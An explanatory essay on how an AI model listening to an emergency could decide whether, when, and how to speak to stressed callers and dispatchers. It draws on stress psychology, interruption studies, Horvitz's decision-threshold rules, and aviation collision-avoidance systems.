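# How an AI assistant should time and phrase interventions for people under acute stress

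## What happens to a person's thinking under acute stress?

An AI assistant that is listening to or watching an emergency can intervene, which here means saying something, showing something or playing a sound, unasked or in reply, to change what a person does next. Whether the intervention helps depends a good deal on that person's state. Most of what researchers know about that state comes from psychology laboratories and accident investigations, and much of it predates AI assistants.

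Suppose a woman finds her father on the kitchen floor and calls 911. As the dispatcher asks for her address, an AI assistant on the line detects the father's slow, snoring breaths and estimates a high probability of cardiac arrest. The assistant may not need to speak at all, since the dispatcher may be about to reach the same conclusion. If it does speak, it could interrupt her as she gives the address or wait a few seconds for her to finish. Waiting too long would delay chest compressions, but interrupting could make her lose her thread, and the ambulance may then go to the wrong house. The assistant also needs words that will work for someone who is crying and has never given compressions. Its designers may have settled whether, when and how it speaks months earlier.

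### Stress, startle and load

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental reaction to a threat or demand that a person feels unable to meet. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015), takes this view from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. When a person notices a challenge, their heart speeds up, their breathing quickens and their attention turns to the problem. Their performance may well improve at this stage. Stress in the strict sense begins when they doubt that they can cope. The doubt causes anxiety, which uses up attention and memory they need for coping. The same emergency on the kitchen floor can therefore be stressful for the daughter and merely demanding for a paramedic.

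Startle is a fast, hard-wired response to a sudden event such as a loud bang, a lurch of the aircraft or a master caution warning. The person turns towards the source, tenses, feels something like fear and briefly stops what they were doing. Because warnings can startle, a badly designed alert can make the situation worse. Surprise can occur without a sudden event, when what happens doesn't match what the person expected, as when an engine's oil temperature rises slowly for no obvious reason. In some accidents, pilots reacted to a sudden crisis wrongly or hardly at all, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that freezing and denial after severe startle may be more common than the aviation community realizes.

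Cognitive load is how much of a person's working memory a task and its instructions take up. Working memory is what holds a phone number between reading it and dialling it, and it has room for no more than a handful of items. The instruction "put the phone on speaker, kneel beside him and put your hand on the centre of his chest" gives the listener three things to hold before they have done any of them.

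### Attention

Two systems direct attention, one towards a person's goals and the other towards anything loud, sudden or threatening. Dismukes and colleagues favour a theory, from the psychologist Michael Eysenck and others, that anxiety increases the influence of the second system. Anxiety may therefore sharpen focus when the task itself is the threat, but it harms performance when the threat is something else.

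The best-known effect of acute stress on thinking is attentional narrowing, the tendency to fix on a few cues and miss the rest. In a 1970 experiment, people followed a moving target while watching for lights at the edge of their vision. Loud noise made them better at following the target but worse at noticing the lights. A year later, another team simulated a dive for novice divers in a pressure chamber. The divers' heart rates rose and they missed more of the lights, but their performance on the central task did not get worse. Similarly, witnesses to a crime tend to remember the weapon at the expense of the criminal's face.

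The evidence that stress narrows attention is mixed. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Some experimenters found that noise or time pressure helped people ignore the word, while others found that social stress made it harder to ignore. People who had just looked at disturbing photographs did worse at tracking several moving objects among distractors, the opposite of what narrowing would predict. Dismukes and colleagues find no single pattern in these results. They suggest that stressed people are generally worse at distributing attention as the task requires, so one pilot may fixate on a single instrument while another can't settle on any.

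They also point out that the experiments with lights made people do two things at once, so stress may have impaired switching between tasks without narrowing the field of view. The difference matters for an assistant. A voice that tells people where to look next could help somebody who has trouble switching, but it would be one more distraction for somebody who is simply distractible.

Nearly all of these studies concern vision. In one of the few on hearing, people under the stress of public speaking became better at ignoring sound in the ear they were not attending to. This is a problem for voice assistants, since the ignored sound may be the assistant (pilots sometimes fail to hear alarms).

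### Working memory and changes of plan

The best numbers come from *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016), which pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 people. In these experiments, researchers stressed some participants, for instance with a mock job interview or ice-cold water, and compared them with an unstressed group. The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of −0.2 puts the average stressed person at about the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group, and −0.3 at about the 38th.

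| Mental function | Effect of stress (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory: holding and updating information | −0.197 | −0.330 to −0.064 |
| Flexible thinking: dropping one rule for another | −0.300 | −0.577 to −0.023 |
| Ignoring distraction | −0.208 | −0.379 to −0.035 |
| Holding back a habitual response | +0.296 | +0.018 to +0.573 |

These effects are small, and the effect on working memory depended on how much people had to remember. When the task loaded memory heavily (say, matching each letter in a series against the one three places back), the effect was −0.303. When the load was lower, it was −0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is probably the most useful result in the analysis for an assistant's designer, who cannot remove the stress but can decide how much the assistant asks a person to remember.

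Real emergencies are probably worse than the table suggests. The loss of working memory grew with the severity of the stressor and was larger in better-controlled studies. For the cleanest designs at high load, Shields and colleagues estimate an effect of −0.519, or roughly the 30th percentile. They also left out experiments in which people did two tasks at once, because such tasks mix several functions. But a person who follows a voice while working with their hands is doing two tasks at once. In one two-task experiment that Dismukes and colleagues describe, stressed people let a low-priority task interfere more with the important one.

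Some evidence points the other way. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* (2025) reports that military cadets scored better on a test of searching and sequencing after a parachute jump. However, the test was simpler than most of the laboratory tests, and the cadets took it after the jump rather than during the fall.

Flexible thinking matters in emergencies because first impressions are often wrong. A daughter who has decided that her father fainted must drop that idea before she'll start compressions. Laboratory tests of flexibility measure this ability to drop a rule that has stopped working. The estimate that stress impairs it rests on only six studies with 280 people, and its interval nearly touches zero. A 2023 experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found the opposite effect. An assistant's designer should expect a stressed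 person to find it hard to change plans, but without much confidence about how hard.

The last two rows of the table are in dispute. Dang (2017), in *Commentary: The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued test by test that Shields and colleagues had put many of the tests in the wrong category, which would make the split between "ignoring" and "holding back" misleading. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the sorting followed earlier research and that the literature gives Dang's alternative little support. The improvement in holding back a response is too uncertain to rely on. The dispute does not affect the working memory result.

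### Practised skills, and what goes wrong in cockpits

Highly practised actions hold up better under stress because they run more or less automatically and need little working memory, which anxiety reduces. In one flight-simulator study, novice pilots performed worse under stress, but very experienced pilots did not. On tasks unrelated to flying, both groups declined equally, which suggests that practice, not a calmer temperament, protected the experienced pilots.

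Dismukes and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 airline accidents and identified 212 errors by the crews. The largest group, 50 errors, involved failing to understand or correctly assess what was happening. Crews mismanaged competing demands 36 times, forgot a required action another 36 times, and communicated badly 30 times. Poor decisions accounted for only 16 errors, and clumsy physical handling for 10, under 5% of the total.

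The reviewers could not separate the effects of stress from those of high workload, time pressure and novelty, and they had no comparison group of crews who had handled similar emergencies well. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from the laboratory work. Crews could mostly still perform physical tasks, but they had trouble understanding the situation and keeping track of what remained to be done. An assistant might be able to help with both.

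Even with a practised routine, a person has to judge when to start it and whether it's working, and anxiety uses up the mental resources those judgements need. Most emergencies also combine rehearsed tasks with new ones. Airline pilots rehearse the first response to an engine fire, but they can't rehearse choosing where to land because that depends on the fuel, the weather and their location.

### Does performance follow an inverted U?

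A popular claim, usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law after a 1908 experiment, is that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U. If so, an assistant might try to keep people near the top of the curve.

Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) revisited Yerkes and Dodson's findings in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. Yerkes and Dodson had used electric shocks of varying strength to train mice to tell two shades apart. When the choice was easy (black against white), stronger shocks made the mice learn faster, with no downturn. A medium shock worked best only when the choice was hard (black against grey). In the 1950s, Donald Hebb and other leading psychologists asserted, without citing the mouse study, that performance always falls when arousal gets too high, and later writers called Hebb's curve the Yerkes-Dodson law.

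Views on the simplified inverted-U curve still differ. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, found no factual basis for it as applied to stress at work. But *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* (2026) describes broad agreement that an intermediate range of arousal is best for cognitive tasks, and *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains optimal coding at moderate arousal* (2024) lists inverted Us in mice detecting sounds and in people telling pitches apart.

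Part of the disagreement is probably about arousal, the horizontal axis of the inverted-U curve. A drowsy mouse and a terrified caller belong on the same axis only if arousal is one thing. Dismukes and colleagues complain that stress researchers never measure it directly. Instead, researchers assume that it rises with, say, task difficulty, and draw an idealized curve without data points. The curve is also too easy to fit after the fact. In *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance* (2025), a study of police officers in simulated mental-health crises, those who made a lethal error of judgement had lower heart rates. The suggested explanation is that they had not yet reached the peak of the curve, but if their heart rates had been high, the same errors could have been explained by placing them past the peak.

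So the inverted U holds for some difficult tasks but not as a general law. An assistant can't use it to time an intervention either, because it can't tell where on the curve a person is. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed a better guide in 1959. He argued that strong emotion reduces the number of cues a person can use, which helps with tasks that need few cues and hurts those that need many. Chest compressions need few cues once they are under way, while working out whether the father is breathing normally needs more.

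### Three kinds of recipient

The implications for an assistant depend on the person it is helping. A trained operator, such as a pilot, clinician or dispatcher, can fall back on practised routines, instruments, checklists and usually colleagues. The assistant is one of several sources, and the operator can often check what it says. The main risk is that it distracts the operator from something they were handling well. It may be able to help by filling gaps in communication between team members, who seek and share less information under stress.

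The untrained helper, like the daughter in the kitchen, has no routine to follow. She has to hold each step she hears in working memory until she has done it, so the length of an instruction matters far more to her than to a paramedic. She also has little way to tell a bad instruction from a good one. She may still be able to act despite her distress, as many callers do, but it leaves her relying on the voice for nearly everything.

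Some users are themselves the person in distress, such as someone having a panic attack or trapped in a car. They may only need to breathe slowly or stay put. Some will be alone with the assistant's voice, and others won't be able to take it in at all. Laboratory evidence is scarcest for this group. Shields and colleagues included only people without a known psychiatric disorder, and experimenters may not put volunteers in real mortal danger.

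One emergency call can involve all three. The dispatcher is a trained operator, and the daughter is a helper who may become the person in distress if her father does not respond. If an assistant detects a possible cardiac arrest, it might therefore do better to show a line of text on the dispatcher's screen than to speak to the daughter.

### Where assistants were in use in late 2026

Emergency call centers had begun to adopt AI, mainly for peripheral tasks. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure does not separate centers that rely on AI from those only considering it. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will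 never replace human staff. Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts similarly planned to phase in AI for non-emergency calls, with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

Seattle's fire department used AI to analyze medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The department began using it on live calls in 2023 and, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of bias based on accent, disability and race. Experts have called for the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

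Evidence that such systems help is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published since January 2021, most of which developed a model on past records. Only two were randomized trials, and they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch outcomes. Two studies used large language models, one on test scenarios and one to simulate conversations between dispatchers and callers.

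Outside the call centres, simpler devices already intervene without being asked. Some smartwatches detect a hard fall, prompt the wearer to confirm they are all right, and call for help if there is no response. Since the 1970s, airliners have carried systems that tell the crew to pull up when the plane is too close to the ground, though these only play fixed phrases.

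## What does an interruption cost, and when does it cost least?

A fall alert on a wrist and a terrain warning in a cockpit both pull a person's attention away from something else. Sometimes the interrupted task hardly matters, but the woman in the kitchen was giving her address. If an assistant cuts in halfway through, she has to remember where she stopped. Psychologists have studied how people resume interrupted tasks, mostly with volunteers at computers, and can explain fairly well what goes wrong.

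### How people lose their place

*Memory for goals* treats losing one's place as ordinary forgetting. In this paper, Altmann and Trafton (2002) use "goal" for any intention to do something, such as telling the dispatcher the house number. Earlier theories pictured goals as a stack of plates: a new goal goes on top, and finishing it uncovers the old one, intact. Altmann and Trafton do without the stack. In their model every goal has a level of activation, which is roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. A simplified formula gives the level:

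activation = ln(*n* / √*T*)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it. To use invented numbers, suppose the daughter formed the goal of giving her address 25 seconds ago and has called it to mind ten times. Its activation is ln(10/5), or about 0.7. The assistant then tells her to put the phone on speaker, and over the next four seconds she calls that to mind ten times too. The new goal's activation is ln(10/2), or about 1.6, so she acts on that one. The old goal is less active only because it is older. Activation also fluctuates at random, so she will sometimes act on the old goal anyway.

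The caller usually needs a reminder to return to her old goal. In the model, a cue makes the goal more active if she linked the two before the interruption took hold and the cue is present again afterwards. A half-completed form is a good cue because she can still see it. A half-spoken address leaves nothing to look at, but the dispatcher can supply a cue by asking for the street again. An assistant could likewise end its interruption by reminding her what she was saying. This should help if the model is right, but Altmann and Trafton tested the model on a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and it may not hold for a frightened caller.

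### Resumption lag

The resumption lag is the time a person needs to pick up a task again after an interruption. There can also be a gap between an alert and the interruption itself, as when a phone rings for a few seconds before anyone answers it. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people use that gap to prepare to resume the task.

Seventeen staff at a US Navy laboratory planned tank missions in a computer game. The game disappeared 30 times for each person, and each time they spent about half a minute classifying aircraft as hostile or neutral. Eight people saw a flashing window eight seconds before each interruption, and the other nine got no warning. Everyone talked aloud so the researchers could hear whether they were preparing, as when one person said, "adjust the munitions to get below the payload level when I come back".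 The warned group prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the unwarned group.

In the first session, people given the eight-second warning resumed their task about four seconds faster than those who weren't. By the second session there was no detectable difference, because the unwarned group had got better at resuming. The warning took longer than the time it saved, but Trafton and colleagues calculate from the model that one or two seconds should work as well. I expect the first session to be the better guide for an assistant, since few callers get to practise being interrupted in an emergency. A short lead-in, perhaps the caller's name and a brief pause, might therefore save more time than it takes, provided it doesn't startle them.

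Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving a similar puzzle and found that they took longer to retrieve their goal after longer or more complex interruptions.

### Interruptions of a few seconds

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested whether very short interruptions do harm. They had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, students reported whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, at N whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so students had to remember where they were. Because the initials spell a familiar word, mistakes in the order were lapses, not signs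 that students didn't know it.

About every six steps, the computer replaced the task with a few characters to copy. Copying took 4.4 seconds on average in the first experiment, which used four characters, and 2.8 seconds in the second, which used two.

| | Wrong step just after an interruption | Wrong step otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4-second interruption | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8-second interruption | 4.3% | 2.0% |

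The longer interruption caused one extra sequence error in about 25 interruptions, and the shorter interruption caused one in a little over 40. That rate may be tolerable for an instruction that could save a life, but not for a stream of minor remarks. Sequence errors increased only on the first step after an interruption, and students who chose the right step carried it out as accurately as usual.

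Fading alone can't explain the result, since the shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step primes the next, and that an interruption stops this priming. The students didn't slow down much, which suggests they barely noticed anything wrong. They took 0.3 seconds longer over the first step after a 4.4-second interruption, and no longer than usual after a 2.8-second one. An assistant that watches for hesitation would therefore miss many of these errors. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, which could mean a double dose if the step were giving a drug.

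Some interruptions do no harm. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interrupted people made choices that were no worse overall, apparently because they remembered part of what they had learned before the interruption and built on it. Altmann and colleagues note that an interruption can also reduce errors, for instance by rousing someone whose attention has drifted, though that seems more relevant to a night shift than to an emergency.

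### Cockpits and hospital wards

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an airliner crash at Detroit in 1987. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) describes how an air traffic controller interrupted the crew during a checklist with new taxi instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The crew never went back to the checklist and took off without setting the flaps. When the aircraft got into trouble, they blamed windshear, the hazard they had just heard about. Investigators also found that the automatic flap warning had no electrical power, so neither the checklist nor the warning caught the mistake. One crash can't show how often this happens.

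*Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010) is an observational study of 98 nurses giving 4,271 doses of medicine at two Sydney hospitals. The nurses were interrupted in just over half of the cases. They made a clinical error, such as giving the wrong dose, in 25% of the cases without an interruption and 39% of those with three. In a 2018 study of 36 emergency doctors, Westbrook and colleagues found that prescribing errors were nearly three times as frequent when the doctors were interrupted. Doctors with a larger working memory made fewer of these errors, as we would expect from the memory account.

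These studies can't show that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated drug has more steps to get wrong, and it also takes longer to prepare, which gives colleagues more time to interrupt. A bad shift produces more interruptions and also more tired, hurried staff. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences. Some interruptions also prevent errors, as when a colleague points out an allergy, so a simple count combines helpful interruptions with harmful ones.

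Still, the UNRAVEL experiment assigned interruptions at random, and it found the kinds of errors one would expect on a ward. I think the two kinds of evidence together make it likely that interruptions cause some of the medication errors, but we can't tell from the hospital figures how large the effect is. Some hospitals have already tried to protect drug rounds from all interruptions.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

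McFarlane distinguished four ways for a computer to interrupt someone and compared them in a game. Thirty-six people moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building and bounce each one three times to safety. During each four-and-a-half-minute round, 80 small matching puzzles also arrived. An open puzzle hid the game, which kept running. McFarlane told the players that the two tasks were equally important.

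| Method | In the game | A possible equivalent for an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Each puzzle appeared at once | Speak as soon as there is something to say |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced a puzzle, and the player chose when to open it | Show a marker on the dispatcher's screen and wait for a click |
| Mediated | Software held puzzles back while several diplomats were in the air | Estimate how busy the person is and wait for a lull |
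| Scheduled | Puzzles appeared in batches every 25 seconds | Speak only at fixed intervals |

Players did best overall with the negotiated method. But they finished the puzzles slightly sooner with the immediate method, which McFarlane recommends where small delays are critical.

That exception covers many emergencies. Negotiation also needs a recipient with enough attention to spare to notice an offer, judge it and put it off. A dispatcher with a screen can often do this. The daughter can't click on anything while she has both hands on her father's chest, and asking her aloud for permission to interrupt would itself interrupt her.

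An assistant that decides when to speak is using the mediated method. This method did not come first in the game, but that is weak evidence of how well it could work, because McFarlane's software only counted the diplomats in the air. A modern system could use far more information, such as what the caller is saying and whether she has stopped to listen. But McFarlane also notes that people who delegate their interruptions to a mediator then have to supervise it, and better software may not remove that difficulty.

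### Breakpoints

An assistant that waits for a lull needs to be able to recognize one. Usually this means looking for a breakpoint, a moment between two steps of a task when the person has little to hold in mind. The daughter reaches a small breakpoint when she finishes saying the street name and a larger one when the dispatcher has the whole address.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people computer tasks that each took about half a minute, such as adding numbers, counting words and filling in a form. Now and then a news item or a stock-market question appeared, and they had to deal with it at once. These interruptions came in the middle of a task for half of the people and between tasks for the other half, and the work was otherwise the same.

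In the first group, interrupted tasks took longer than uninterrupted ones, from 3% longer for the form to 27% longer for counting words, not including the time spent on the interruption. But the two groups' overall times on the main tasks did not differ detectably, which Bailey and Konstan attribute to the large variation between people.

The other results do compare the groups. People interrupted in mid-task rated the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, depending on the task. On a scale from 20 to 80, their anxiety rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 points for the others. An assistant may do more harm by making a frightened person more anxious than by delaying them a few seconds.

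The mid-task group also made twice as many errors, about two in every ten tasks instead of one. They made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan's explanation is that people who expect an interruption keep some attention in reserve for it. If so, an assistant that often interrupts could do harm even while it is silent. In the UNRAVEL experiment, by contrast, interruptions caused extra errors immediately afterward. I suspect they didn't here because the numbers to be added were still on the screen when people came back to them, whereas the UNRAVEL students had to remember which step was next.

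Other experiments broadly support the use of breakpoints. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, divided tasks at the points where one event seems to end and another to begin, and found that the timing of an interruption affected people's emotional state and their opinion of the system. Iqbal, Adamczyk and colleagues (2005), in *Towards an Index of Opportunity*, measured mental effort by pupil size, which increases with it. Effort fell between steps and fell further between larger parts of the task.

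Even at a breakpoint, people can be affected by the task they just finished. The people Bailey and Konstan interrupted between tasks were more annoyed when the previous task had been hard, and one wanted a break before dealing with anything else. An assistant should probably pause briefly after a difficult step if there is time.

### Help timed by skin and mouse

A language model can also try to detect that somebody is struggling and offer help immediately, instead of holding a message until a task ends. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, built such a system and tested it on 32 people answering multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. The system estimated each person's mental load from the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, and from mouse movements such as hovering and changing direction. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system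 opened a window offering help. People who accepted could select any part of the question for the model to explain.

The threshold moved after every question. If the system hadn't offered help and the person got the answer wrong, the threshold dropped sharply so that help would come sooner next time. If the person turned down help and got the answer right, the threshold rose sharply. Liu and colleagues compared this "aligned" rule with a "misaligned" one that moved the threshold the opposite way, and with random changes. Each person first answered a block of questions without help, then tried all three.

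| Condition | Correct answers | Offers of help accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First block, no help | 41% | – |
| Misaligned timing | 51% | 39% |
| Random timing | 55% | 44% |
| Aligned timing | 62% | 68% |

The paper's headline is that aligned help improved accuracy by 21%. That is the difference in percentage points between the aligned condition and the first block. Random timing achieved 14 of those 21 points, so the gain from good timing is more like 7 points over random and 10 over misaligned. Even that may not be purely an effect of timing. People in the aligned condition accepted about ten explanations in 20 questions, against six or seven in the other conditions, so they simply got more help. (Liu and colleagues would reply that people accepted more because the offers came at better moments, which is plausible.)

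The bigger problem is that the task was a survey, not an emergency. Nobody was in danger, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The system had advance information about which questions were hard and feedback after each one on whether the answer was right. An assistant on an emergency call would have neither. The caller's arousal would also be high throughout, for reasons that have little to do with whether they need an explanation. Even in the laboratory, the aligned system's judgments matched people's own reports of whether they needed help only 61% of the time.

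Bailey and Konstan's results favour interrupting when mental load is low, while Liu and colleagues offered help when it was high. I think both can be right, because the interruptions differed in whether they related to the task. Answering a stock-market question while adding up numbers, or copying letters during UNRAVEL, is unrelated work, whereas an explanation of the question someone is stuck on may reduce their load. By the same reasoning, "push harder" probably disrupts the daughter less in the middle of compressions than "is the front door unlocked?" would. So an assistant should consider whether its message relates to what the person is doing, as well as how busy they are, and save unrelated messages for a breakpoint where it can.

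Several of Liu's participants also came to expect help and waited for it, and some were frustrated when it didn't come. Waiting wastes a little time on a survey, but in an emergency it could delay urgent action.

### When no breakpoint comes

In nearly all of these experiments, delaying an interruption did little harm. Bailey and Konstan's tasks lasted half a minute, so an interruption due halfway through could wait about 15 seconds without hurting anyone. If the father's heart has stopped, the same delay leaves him without compressions for another 15 seconds.

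Some activities in an emergency also have no natural breakpoint. Chest compressions continue until help arrives or the helper is exhausted. A daughter who believes her father has fainted may keep patting his face and calling his name for as long as he doesn't respond. She is the person who most needs interrupting, but an assistant that waits for her to finish would let her continue.

A designer can instead limit the wait, so that the assistant speaks at the next breakpoint or when the limit runs out, whichever comes first. The right limit depends on how the harm of delay compares with the harm of interrupting. For a suspected cardiac arrest it might be a couple of seconds, about long enough for her to finish saying the house number.

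## How can an assistant work out whether to speak, and when?

A limit of a couple of seconds is only a guess. To do better, a designer has to measure the harm of silence and the harm of interrupting on the same scale. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research developed a way to do this in the 1990s, mostly for office software, and people who build assistants from language models still use versions of it.

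### The basic rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut used the words of the message to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz assigned values to acting and to not acting, both for when the user wants help and for when they don't. The program then chose the option with the higher average value, given that probability.

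The four values reduce to two differences. Let B be the benefit of speaking, compared with silence, when the person needs help, and let C be the cost of speaking when they don't. If p is the chance that they need help, speaking gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. So the assistant should speak when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that telling the daughter to start compressions does 100 units of good if her father's heart has stopped. Only the ratio of good to harm matters, not the units. If she is standing by the phone with nothing to do, a mistaken instruction might do 5 units of harm, and the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. If she is in the middle of a delicate step, such as giving the address, it might do 40, and the threshold is 40/140, or about 29%. An assistant that puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 15% should speak in the first case and hold back in the second. The lower threshold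 is justified because missing an arrest does so much more harm than giving a needless instruction, even though an assistant that speaks at 5% will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

Stress can raise or lower the threshold for speaking. Horvitz noted that it rises when the user is deep in another task and falls when the user is rushed, because missing help then does more harm. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011), which concerns software that monitors team operations, suggests ignoring or postponing some kinds of alert in high-stress situations. The daughter's memory is overloaded, so any interruption does more harm, but the benefit of an instruction about her father's heart has risen far more. The assistant should probably lower its threshold for saying "start compressions" and raise it for "unlock the front door".

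### How much a message adds

B is smaller than it first appears, because the person might have found out anyway. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applies this to email, where an alert about a new message only saves the time until the user would have checked the inbox unprompted. The method multiplies that time by the rate at which delay does harm, then subtracts the expected harm of interrupting. To calculate the harm of interrupting, the program estimates what the user is attending to from their calendar, keyboard activity and sounds in the office, and averages over the possibilities.

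Suppose an emergency dispatcher is about to ask about the father's breathing and would recognize the cardiac arrest in five seconds. An alert on the dispatcher's screen would start compressions at most five seconds earlier. If the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the arrest for two minutes, the same alert could start them up to two minutes earlier. An assistant therefore needs to predict what people will do without its help, as well as what is wrong with the patient. Even if it is sure of a cardiac arrest, it has little to add when the daughter is already doing good compressions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for software agents, where two situations can carry the same risk of failure but differ greatly in how much an intervention would improve them.

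The person may also reject the help. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a user needs help separately from the chance that they would accept it. Its system speaks when the chance of acceptance exceeds C / (C + *n*B), where *n* is the chance of need. With B at 100, C at 5 and a 50% chance of need, the chance of acceptance has to be more than about 9%. This rule makes sense for the coding and writing tasks it was tested on, where people mostly know what they want, but it's riskier in the kitchen. A daughter who is convinced that her father has fainted may well reject the instruction she most needs, so when rejection is likely, the assistant should rephrase the instruction rather than stay silent.

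### Waiting, asking and being wrong

The basic rule compares speaking now with never speaking, but an assistant can also wait a moment and learn more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the father is in arrest, and that speaking now gains 100 points if he is and loses 5 if he isn't. Speaking now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5 = 16 points. Suppose also that his next breath, or its absence, would show whether he is in arrest, and that waiting for it would reduce the gain from 100 points to 95. Waiting is worth 0.2 × 95 = 19 points, so the assistant should wait, even though 20% is well above the basic rule's 5% threshold.

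In this simple case, waiting is better as long as the delay would harm a person in need by less than (1 − p)C/p. That is 20 points when p is 20% and about 3 when p is 60%. These are upper limits, because real evidence rarely settles the question. After waiting for one more snoring breath, the assistant will have lost time and may be almost as unsure as before.

An assistant can decide in the same way whether to spend more time thinking. The system built by Fu and colleagues makes a quick estimate first and reasons at length only when that estimate is close enough to the threshold that more reasoning could change the decision, which happened in about 11% of cases. Compared with using quick estimates alone, this raised a combined score for catching real needs and avoiding false alarms from 83% to 88%, and added only 20 milliseconds to the slower responses.

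Horvitz also let the program ask the user a question. Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want it, but it also helps less when they do. Suppose asking "Is he breathing normally?" is worth 85 if the father is in arrest, because the answer takes time, and −2 if he isn't. Then the assistant should stay silent if the probability of arrest is below about 2%, ask if it is between 2% and 17%, and give the instruction if it is higher.

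False alerts also do harm later, because people who have heard several tend to discount the next one. If a mistaken instruction does 5 units of harm immediately and another 10 by weakening later responses, the threshold for speaking rises from 5% to 13%. This later harm matters more for a dispatcher who hears the assistant on every shift than for a caller who may use it once.

ACAS X, an aviation warning system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, does this whole calculation. It makes a new decision every second. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that its designers set a large penalty for a near collision, a small one for each instruction, and further penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision,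 finding the action with the lowest expected penalty for each position one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. The expected penalty for staying silent therefore takes into account the chance to speak later. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the system stays silent in normal flight to avoid distracting the pilot.

An assistant on an emergency call can't copy this directly, because nobody can model a frightened family in a kitchen as well as engineers can model two aircraft. A few numbers describe where the aircraft are and how they are moving, and engineers know how those numbers can change in a second.

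### The deadline

Some harm arrives at a definite moment, and help that comes after it is useless. Four things have to fit into the time left:

detection + words until the person can act + reaction + action < time until harm

Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2026), in *Timing the Message*, give the example of a car joining a motorway. They assume that each word takes an average of 0.3 seconds. A driver can act before hearing the whole message, so the delay depends on how many words it takes before the instruction is clear.

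| Message | Words until the driver can act | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Slow down!" | 2 of 2 | 0.6 s |
| "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right" | 4 of 11 | 1.2 s |
| The same message with the reason first | 11 of 11 | 3.3 s |

Suppose the cars will collide in 4 seconds. The assistant takes half a second to detect the danger, the driver takes a second to react, and slowing down enough takes a second and a half. That leaves one second for words, which is enough for "Slow down!" but not for "Ease off the gas." With another half-second, there would be time for either, and the longer message would be better, because a driver who hears only "Slow down!" may brake so hard that the car behind runs into them. Putting the reason first would delay the instruction by 2.1 seconds, far more than the extra time the longer instruction takes.

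The sum also gives the last moment at which speaking can help, which limits how long the assistant can wait for better evidence. In a simplified model of ACAS X, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that with fewer than five seconds to a possible collision the best action is to give no alert, presumably because the pilot could no longer change the outcome. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was designed to replace, assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond. An assistant that has missed the deadline for one instruction may still have time for another, such as an instruction to call an ambulance when it is too late to avoid a crash.

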